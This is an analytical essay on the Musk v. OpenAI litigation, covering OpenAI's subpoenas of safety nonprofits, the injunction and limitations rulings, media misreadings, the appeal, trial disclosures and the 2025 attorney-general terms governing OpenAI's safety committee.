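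OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas the same day. He said that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed who funded it. He wrote that it raised legitimate questions "for a safety policy organization to side with Elon (?)" and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He argued that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect questions and that subpoenas are a routine way to ask them. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job and that the one in this case had called ahead.

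Parts of this are reasonable. OpenAI had filed a countersuit accusing Musk of harassment, and evidence that he had secretly organized its critics would have supported it. OpenAI also knew that competitors were lobbying against the restructuring. Meta, which builds its own AI models, had written to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop it (The Markup, 2025). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

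Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, had not been behind its work on legislation and had never spoken to anyone there. Encode had also stated in its brief that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, thought this statement should have settled the matter. It does not quite settle it, because it covers only money meant for the brief and so would not show OpenAI who paid Encode's salaries.

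The AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to Kwon's suspicion by saying that most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. If so, a safety group would probably have opposed it even without any connection to Musk, so its opposition is poor evidence of a connection.

Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests, which he thought would reassure people. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced them along with much of the argument that followed. (He sides firmly with Calvin.) Six of the requests concerned Musk, Meta or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much wider:

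- Documents that would identify every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates.
- Everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it.
- Everything it had about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

The last of these caused the most anger. SB 53, which became law at the end of September, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Encode was campaigning for it when the deputy arrived. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate supporters of the bill.

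Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. That may be normal practice, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI asked about more than Musk's involvement. The request mentions coordination with Musk as one example of what OpenAI wanted, so Encode would have had to hand over private messages about the bill that had nothing to do with him.

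Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered similar cases for 20 years and never heard of a company behaving like this, thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, rather than set out to intimidate anyone. Kwon made that harder to believe by calling the subpoenas routine. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought he might be risking his career by saying so.

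Encode objected to the subpoenas and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said in October that the period for gathering evidence was over and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Neither described any attempt to have a judge enforce the subpoenas. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had told OpenAI on or shortly before 29 August that it would have to wait for more evidence about the bid and Meta's part in it. The ruling was not about Encode, but it dealt with some of the same subjects as the subpoenas.

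Encode had to spend time dealing with lawyers for a company worth half a trillion dollars, though it did not hand over any private messages. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

### Did filing a brief cause the subpoenas?

Kwon's explanation was that Encode had inserted itself into the case. If that was the real reason, groups that had stayed out of the case should have been left alone.

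Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. Encode appears to be the only one of the seven that had filed a brief. Page checked the Midas Project, the campaign group Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and none of the three had filed one, although LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, was the lawyer who signed Encode's.

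According to Page, the groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. The Midas Project had organized an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, asking OpenAI to be more transparent about it. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, received a subpoena much like Calvin's, except that it did not mention SB 53. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Instead, OpenAI wanted every document he had about its governance and investors. He said complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to.

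Kwon then gave a broader reason. He said that several organizations "ran campaigns backing his opposition" to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was paying them. By that standard, a group could attract suspicion just by agreeing with Musk about the restructuring, even if it had not entered the lawsuit. Yet Page said that all the groups he knew of had criticized Musk in public.

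Some of the evidence for a connection was weak. OpenAI suspected another of the seven, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that the house belonged to an elderly couple who had named the company after their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

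A group clearly didn't have to file a brief to be subpoenaed, but filing may have made a subpoena more likely. Testing that would require counting the critics who neither filed a brief nor received a subpoena, and nobody seems to have done so. Page himself had worked on one of the campaigns without being subpoenaed, which he jokingly put down to living in London. But OpenAI made very similar demands of Encode and the Midas Project, which suggests that filing made little difference to how much a group had to hand over.

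### Speaking without siding with Musk

An amicus does not have to support either party. Encode could have explained the duties of a charity's directors without asking for the injunction, though the judge would then have had to work out what followed from them. A neutral brief might have been most useful if Musk had won and the court had turned to remedies. OpenAI would have wanted as little change as possible and Musk owned a competitor, so neither was a reliable guide to what would protect the charity. But people described the federal agencies as Musk's supporters even though the agencies were neutral, and they would probably have described a small nonprofit the same way.

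Sworn testimony would have suited the former employees better, because they had facts to offer. A subpoenaed witness has not volunteered to help either side, and the opposing side can test the witness's account. Jurors at the 2026 trial heard from a former safety employee and a former director. But the parties choose the witnesses and the questions, so a person whose main worry is the safety of future models may spend an hour on the stand talking about Altman's honesty. A witness who takes a fee from one side, as Russell did, also gives up much of the independence that makes testimony valuable.

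Letters to the attorneys general avoided most of these problems. Anyone could write one without standing or a judge's permission, and the attorneys general had the power to act. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been pressing Bonta to investigate OpenAI since the board fired Altman in 2023, before Musk sued. Its later *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* cited his claim that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. The group could use what Musk had found without asking anyone to rule in his favor.

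Larger coalitions later opposed the restructuring. Encode, LASST and others supported Not For Private Gain, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. A separate coalition of labor and charitable organizations also objected.

The groups that wrote letters were still drawn into the dispute somewhat. Meta, a competitor, had also written a letter. Musk's lawyer told Tong that the labor and charity coalition and the former employees had joined Musk in urging a stop to the conversion. Musk's side was therefore claiming them as allies, while OpenAI was accusing others of being his agents. LASST, which had written letters but filed nothing in court, received a subpoena.

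The letter writers at least reached officials who could bargain with OpenAI over its structure. Both attorneys general approved a restructuring with oversight conditions in October 2025, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Musk's case reached a jury six months later.

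## What the rulings decided and how they were read

Musk lost the two rulings that mattered most to his charitable trust claim. On 4 March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and on 18 May 2026 she adopted a jury's finding that he had sued too late. Some people who worry about AI safety saw the first ruling as a victory despite Musk's loss. After the second, Musk and OpenAI's lawyer both made claims about the ruling that went well beyond what the jury had decided.

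### The test for an injunction

A preliminary injunction gives a plaintiff part of what he wants before he has proved his case, so judges rarely grant one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said in its order that Musk had to show four things: that he was likely to win, that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships between the two sides favored him, and that the injunction served the public interest. The Ninth Circuit allows a "sliding scale", on which a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on another.

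Three of Musk's four requests did badly. xAI said OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors, but its main evidence was three newspaper articles, which the judge called "classic hearsay". xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, which made it hard to argue that the alleged instruction was ruining it. The requests about overlapping boards and self-dealing failed because Musk's side had no right to bring them.

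His request to stop the conversion did much better.

| What Musk had to show | What the judge wrote about the conversion |
|---|---|
| He would probably win | A "toss-up" |
| Irreparable harm | Using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause it |
| The balance of hardships favored him | It "would certainly tip" his way if a trust existed and OpenAI had breached it |
| The public would benefit | Preventing or remedying a breach would be in the public interest if a trust existed |

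The toss-up was over whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. He had no gift agreement, only emails. When Altman described his plans in June 2015, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world", Musk replied "Agree on all." When Brockman wrote about the organization's altruistic aims the following March, Musk answered "Sounds good." These emails set out few terms for gifts of tens of millions of dollars. Still, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of any commitment, because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about the nonprofit when he seemed upset. But she also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

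She then wrote that the other three factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". The sliding scale therefore did not help Musk. A strong public interest might have made up for a doubtful case, but she had made the public interest depend on the merits of that same case.

One can quarrel with that reasoning. Judges weigh hardships partly to ask who would suffer more if they guessed wrong, and a completed conversion would have been much harder to undo than a few months' delay. Gonzalez Rogers went some way to meet the problem by offering a trial in the fall of 2025 on this claim alone, when the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. (The trial in fact began in April 2026.)

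Two footnotes matter to how people later read the order. In one, the judge wrote that Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm", though she did not need to rely on it. In the other, she refused to dismiss the claim on OpenAI's argument that Musk lacked standing. She found his standing as a donor "sufficient" for this motion, citing a modern trend towards letting donors sue.

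### A victory in disguise?

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, argued that newspapers were wrong to treat the order as a defeat for Musk. He said the judge doubted Musk's standing but had essentially written that the injunction would be justified if Musk clearly had it. Lovely concluded that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who undoubtedly had standing, could each sue with "a strong likelihood of success".

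Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, took a similar view in an interview with the nonprofit-law expert Rose Chan Loui. He called standing a slightly boring technical question. On the more interesting question of whether OpenAI was violating the public's trust, he said the judge "has seemed very sympathetic to Musk". Chan Loui agreed that the judge was sympathetic, but said the passage about tax benefits didn't really make sense to her.

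The title of one online thread, *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct*, went further and presented a toss-up as a probable win. A commenter who said they had no legal training replied that the footnote on standing did not fit this hopeful reading. The commenter thought the judge doubted whether a trust or contract existed, which is a question about the merits.

The commenter read the ruling correctly. Gonzalez Rogers had accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion and still called his chances a toss-up. An unnamed former OpenAI employee gave Musk better odds on almost the same question, telling Lovely that if Musk had standing, his chance of winning on the merits was "definitely over 75%" and might be 90%.

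Which doubt the judge had matters in practice. If Musk only lacked standing, another plaintiff could have avoided the problem. But if his gifts never created a trust, no plaintiff could have won by arguing that OpenAI had breached one. The attorneys general had a separate argument, because they could rely on the charitable purposes in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation regardless of what Musk and Altman had said to each other. So Lovely was probably right that they were in a better position than Musk, though the order gives very little indication of how their case would have gone. The judge discussed the right to sue mainly when quoting California's statute on self-dealing, although Lovely wrote that she had "repeatedly emphasized" the attorneys general's standing.

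The former employee argued, more subtly, that courts usually decide as little as they can, so a judge who writes more than she needs to is doing it on purpose. That is often true, but here the four-factor test required the judge to discuss harm and the public interest, and she attached an "if" to most of what she wrote. The exception is her statement that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when public money pays for a nonprofit's conversion. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) called this part of the ruling a "curveball" and quoted the sentence without the conditions around it. That statement is the best support for the hopeful reading, but the judge introduced it as "likewise similar" to the factors that depended on a trust.

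Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA who also spoke to Lovely, called the order "a big win for Musk" because Musk's claim had survived and a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to restructure quickly. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion the previous October could ask for it back if OpenAI did not finish the conversion by October 2026. Dorff also thought OpenAI would have "a very tough road ahead" if Musk had standing. A charity may normally change its purpose only when the old one is defunct, as when the March of Dimes moved on from polio, and OpenAI's purpose of developing safe AI for everyone's benefit was not defunct.

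Joseph Grundfest of Stanford gave perhaps the most accurate short summary, in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. The article's headline was more dramatic than his remarks. Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) was more restrained and also accurately reported both the denial and the toss-up.

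None of these readers seems to have expected the case to be decided on the statute of limitations, which the order does not mention.

### How late was Musk?

California allows three years to sue over a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk filed the federal complaint on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November. Counting back from those dates gives three cut-offs.

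| Claim | Defendants | Date Musk filed it | Time allowed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Knowingly helping the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk was too late on any claim if he knew, or reasonably should have known, about the alleged wrong before its cut-off.

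The differences between the three cut-off dates probably mattered very little. Musk dated his discovery to Microsoft's investment of January 2023, after all three, and Altman had sent him the papers about the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and 2019, before all three. Counting from the state lawsuit that Musk filed on 29 February 2024 and then withdrew would not have helped much, because it would have moved the first cut-off back only to early 2021.

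On the stand, Musk defended his delay in suing by saying that suspecting someone will steal your car is different from having it stolen, according to SFist (2026). The argument has some legal merit, because nobody can sue over a breach that has not happened yet, and Musk's suspicions in 2017 were about what the others might do. But OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, so jurors could reasonably have decided that any breach happened long before August 2021.

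Musk also said he had been too busy to follow events closely. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for the Washington Post, told PBS in an interview published by Bennett and Holmes that Musk admitted to reading only the first page of some documents he had received. That might show he did not know what was happening, but it does not help him with the other half of the test, because someone who had the documents and stopped at the first page arguably should have known.

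### What the jury decided

The nine jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 in the morning and were unanimous. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduced the verdict form, which has answers only to the questions about timing. The jurors did not say whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether anyone had unjustly enriched themselves.

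Their speed tells us something about the evidence on timing and nothing about the rest, which they had no need to discuss.

The verdict also does not show that the jurors trusted Altman. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told them that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" and could not win otherwise, Bloomberg Government reported. Molo was wrong, because a juror could distrust everything Altman said and still conclude from the documents Musk had received that Musk should have sued sooner.

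Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict at once. "There's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot." Musk responded by calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The judge's earlier decisions make it hard to believe that she wanted to be rid of the case. In January 2026 she refused to end it before trial because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew and when. She could have tried to end it then, without three weeks of testimony about Altman's honesty. The jurors were also free to find that Musk had sued in time.

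### How people described the verdict

Most news reports correctly described the verdict as a decision about timing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, wrote that the jury "did not rule on the merits". Al Jazeera's *Musk vs Altman* explained that the verdict did not decide the central question of whether OpenAI betrayed its nonprofit mission. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) gave the reason for the verdict in its headline.

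Writers made errors when they guessed at the jurors' reasons. SFist wrote that OpenAI had argued, "clearly successfully", that the lawsuit was sour grapes and an effort to harm the company. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's point about Musk's own for-profit proposal had "apparently caught on with the jury". The second guess is more plausible, because the proposal was evidence of what Musk knew. But the verdict form has no space for reasons, and jurors could have given the same answers whether they admired Musk or couldn't stand him.

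OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also deliberately read more into the finding than the jury had decided. Outside the courthouse he said that it "confirms" that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Tom's Hardware. Jurors had heard plenty of evidence for that view, but nobody had asked them to rule on it. Microsoft was more careful and described the outcome accurately, telling Goldman that it welcomed the decision "to dismiss these claims as untimely".

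Musk also began with an accurate description. He posted that the judge and jury had "never actually ruled on the merits" and had relied on "a calendar technicality", as quoted in the Washington Examiner. He then said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when. The jury made no such finding. To decide that a claim is too late, jurors only have to determine when the plaintiff knew about the conduct he complains of, not whether it was wrong.

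It is also a little unfair to call the time limit a technicality. Such limits exist partly because memories fade and documents disappear, and much of this case depended on what a few people had said to one another between 2015 and 2018. The finding itself also damaged Musk. He had presented himself as a donor whom Altman's reassurances had misled for years, but the jury concluded that he had known enough, or should have, by the summer of 2021.

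Musk's other complaint was that the judge had given people a license to loot charities if they could "keep the looting quiet for a few years", as UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported. But the time limit for suing starts only when the donor knows or should know about the looting, so it would not start while the looting stayed truly secret. Musk lost because jurors thought OpenAI's plans had not been secret from him. His deadline also would not have bound the state. California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, and the verdict did not change that.

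WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* called the outcome "the worst defeat possible". That may be fair for Musk, who came away with nothing, but for someone who cared only about the safety mission, it could have been worse. If the jury had reached the merits and found that Musk's gifts came with no conditions, OpenAI could have said that a court had examined its founding promises and found them not binding.

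The reporter De Vynck predicted that OpenAI would tell investors, "look, a judge signed off on our situation". That statement would be misleading, because Gonzalez Rogers signed off only on the finding that Musk had sued too late.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) misread the case in a different way, by shifting the subject to antitrust. It suggested that people may remember the case as the first antitrust case of the AI era, "even though antitrust appears nowhere in the complaint". The complaint did contain antitrust claims, which the judge had set aside for the second phase. The commentary is interesting mainly for how little attention it gives to safety. It described the trial as a clash of egos, a governance dispute and "a morality play with few morals".

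None of these accounts cited the verdict as proof that worries about AI are unfounded, and neither did Savitt or Microsoft. That would have been a strange conclusion, since the judge had kept extinction out of Russell's testimony. As with the commercial rival in the earlier probability example, a loss on timing is no reason to become more or less worried. The misreadings instead concerned Musk's motives, Altman's guilt and the future of antitrust law. The lack of misreadings about AI risk is some comfort to safety advocates, but it also suggests that many people had stopped thinking of the case as being about safety.

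### When losing helps

In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the law professor Douglas NeJaime argued that skillful advocates can turn a loss in court to their advantage. Within a movement, a loss can help an organization define what it stands for, rally its supporters and raise money. Advocates can also tell legislators, other officials and the public that the courts have failed and that it is now up to them to act. In *The Upside of Losing* (2013), Ben Depoorter made the related argument that an unfavorable ruling can show what is wrong with existing law more vividly than a victory can.

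The closest precedent is Ledbetter v. Goodyear, which also failed because the claim came too late. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant in Alabama, learned near the end of her career that the company had been paying her less than men in the same job. A jury found that this was discrimination. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against her, 5–4, because she had not complained within 180 days of the decisions that set her pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and urged Congress to change the law. In January 2009 Congress passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which restarts the filing period with each unequal paycheck.

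Musk's defeat would be harder to use in this way. Ledbetter's supporters could truthfully say that a jury had found she was cheated, while Musk said much the same about himself without any such finding. Employees also rarely know what their colleagues earn, so many others could miss the deadline as she had. Musk was a former co-chair who had received the new company's terms by email. Few donors are in his position, and a legislature would have little reason to rewrite the deadline for them.

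Musk also controlled the story that followed. NeJaime's account is about advocates who choose what a defeat will mean, and Musk chose to make this one mean that charities are open to looting, which is a message about donors. Someone campaigning for safety tests would have said instead that OpenAI's safety promises remain unexamined after three weeks of trial, and that only a legislature or an attorney general is likely to examine them. Safety groups were free to say this, but they had to compete with a much more famous plaintiff.

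This research relies on case studies, and people tend to study defeats that a movement later overcame, so it shows that a loss can help but not how often. Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts rarely produce social change by themselves and that lawsuits can draw money and effort away from politics. His objection has less force here because Musk was paying, and safety groups that filed nothing, or a single brief, had spent little on the case and could go back to lobbying.

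Musk may have gained something by losing too, though not in NeJaime's sense. Goldman quoted her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point, not whether Musk ultimately prevailed". A competitor can benefit from a rival's years of legal uncertainty even if it loses the case.

### The appeal

Molo told the judge on the day of the verdict that Musk intended to appeal, and another of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told reporters only "Appeal." *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on 26 May that the legal team was preparing an appeal. No news outlet appears to have reported a filing or ruling in that appeal by early December 2026. A different appeal, in xAI's separate trade-secret lawsuit, reached the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against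 OpenAI* (2026).

The unfinished second phase may explain the silence. In federal court a party can normally appeal only after the judge has dealt with every claim, and the antitrust claims were still undecided. To appeal, Musk would have to get a decision on them, drop them, or persuade Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate judgment on the claims she had already dismissed. Pursuing the antitrust claims does not look attractive. Swift thought the trial had made them no easier to prove, and quoted the judge's impression that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry."

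The appeal will be difficult. The finding on timing is legally the judge's, because the jury only advised her, and an appeals court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, also said after the verdict that an appeal would be difficult. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, made a similar prediction in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, saying that it is "a very rare circumstance that those can be appealed".

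Musk would do better to argue that the judge applied the wrong legal rule, since appeals judges decide questions of law afresh. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* noted that his lawyers had not yet said what they would argue. His stolen-car comparison suggests they might argue that the limitations period should have started with Microsoft's 2023 investment because nothing before it was a breach. But the jury seems to have heard that argument and rejected it as a matter of fact.

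If Musk won his appeal, the court would probably send the case back to Oakland without deciding whether OpenAI had broken a promise. A judge or jury there would then have to answer the questions the first jury left blank. Those questions concern gifts, conditions and enrichment, so a second trial would be no more about AI safety than the first.

An appeal also carries a risk for future donors. Musk said he was appealing because the verdict set a precedent for looting charities, but a trial court's decision does not bind any other court. A published Ninth Circuit opinion would bind federal trial courts across the western states. OpenAI could defend its victory there on other grounds, including that Musk never had standing as a donor. If the judges agreed, future donors would find it harder to sue a charity in federal court over a broken promise, even if they filed on time.

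## What the lawsuit changed despite its plaintiff

Musk lost, but his lawsuit made public OpenAI's private records and sworn testimony from its former leaders. The suit was also under way in May 2025, when OpenAI gave up its plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Musk clearly deserves credit for the disclosures, but his share of the credit for the change of plan is harder to establish because two attorneys general and many campaigners were also pressing OpenAI.

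### What came out in court

Unlike journalists and campaigners, the parties to a lawsuit can force each other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). He also granted Musk's request for evidence on whether Altman and Brockman had conflicts of interest.

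The most striking new material was Brockman's private journal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had quoted a little of it in January 2026, but jurors heard more in May. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Brockman had asked himself the question in its title only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In another entry he considered simply switching to a for-profit company and added, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reported his response that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

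The journal is good evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017, but it is very weak evidence about safety, because someone who hopes to become a billionaire can still test models carefully.

The testimony about Altman's dismissal is more relevant, because a board cannot stop a dangerous release if the chief executive doesn't tell it about one. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said in a recorded deposition that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra reported that she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business.

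Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) noted that such criticisms were not new. Most people had known them from interviews and anonymous sources, but at the trial the critics testified by name and under oath, and faced questions from OpenAI's lawyers.

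Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, told jurors that the company had become more focused on products and had dissolved both her team and the Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. She thought it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that work. News outlets had already reported both closures in 2024. Another safety issue was the deployment of GPT-4 in India, one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

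Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed that Molo's claims were true, so his opinion does not help prove them. Murati's account that Altman misled her about a model's clearance is better evidence because she was describing her own conversation with him.

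Most of this evidence concerns events in 2024 or earlier. It suggests that senior people had trouble finding out whether Altman was following OpenAI's safety procedures, but it does not show how the company tests its models now.

### Who has used the evidence

Congress used some of the evidence from the lawsuit before the trial was over. On 8 May 2026, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), asked Altman for a briefing and for OpenAI's records on conflicts of interest. He cited that week's disclosure that Brockman owned stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and in Altman's family fund. Comer also cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million of his own money.

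Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, two weeks after the verdict. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Brockman's journal from newspaper accounts of the trial, and slightly overstates it by presenting his private notes as the plans of "executives at OpenAI". Most of the state's allegations about safety come from other sources. The state accuses OpenAI of moving up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google and cutting months of safety testing to a week, which former employees had described to reporters in 2024.

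Florida's case could come much closer than Musk's to a trial about AI safety, because it concerns harm the state says ChatGPT has done to its users, including suicides. The state had opened a criminal inquiry in April, so it might well have sued without the journal.

Lawyers in a copyright case unrelated to safety also wanted the journal, and a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give it to the plaintiffs, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

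It is less clear whether the trial prompted ten state attorneys general to write on 12 May to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales. They wanted close scrutiny of OpenAI's planned share offering because of Altman's investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The West Virginia Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, cites no evidence from the trial.

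Officials have therefore used the disclosures mainly to ask about money and honesty. That may still help safety indirectly, since a board that cannot trust its chief executive about his investments has reason to check what he says about safety tests.

### The plan OpenAI gave up

The plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and no control of the business (ProMarket, 2025). The plan of 5 May 2025 kept most of the same steps but left the nonprofit in control (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI would still turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' returns. Any profit above those caps would have gone to the nonprofit, so the charity was still giving up something valuable in exchange for its shares.

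OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Investors likely accepted the new plan because it still lifted the cap. According to the Florida complaint, half of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI doing so by early 2026.

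The concession was real, but OpenAI could afford it. It would have taken much more pressure to make the company keep the caps.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced very similar terms the next day in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return, neither office objected to the restructuring. The main terms on safety and control were:

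- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive whatever safety information its directors get.
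- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company or in its mission. It also pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change.

The rule about directors was an improvement on the May plan. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, said that the company's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other affected people. Encode had warned the judge about that kind of balancing. By October, the directors could no longer consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

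The safety committee's powers were less of a gain, because California's agreement describes them as powers the committee already had. The attorneys general therefore mostly prevented OpenAI from moving or weakening the committee.

At closing, the nonprofit owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent, according to The Next Web, which left roughly 47 percent for employees and other investors. The nonprofit keeps control despite its minority stake through a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint directors. Its board could give those shares up. California would get notice of a change of control, but the agreement does not give it a veto.

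A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's firing is a counterexample, though he was back within five days. The two boards can also share most of their members, since only two of the nonprofit's directors have to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to meet even that requirement.

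McCauley's testimony points to another weakness, which is that Kolter's committee can stop only the releases it knows about. His right to attend meetings and receive information should help, but he still depends on the company's managers to report accurately.

The terms directly address who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, which none of Musk's proposed remedies did. However, the terms don't require an outside audit or any particular safety test.

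### Why OpenAI changed its mind

The attorneys general have the best claim to the credit. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the restructuring and about seven weeks before Musk asked for an injunction. The Markup reported that California's investigation was already under way by January 2025. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that October that it had lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began before Musk's federal suit. (He may have been rounding up, since OpenAI's plan became public only in the fall of 2024.)

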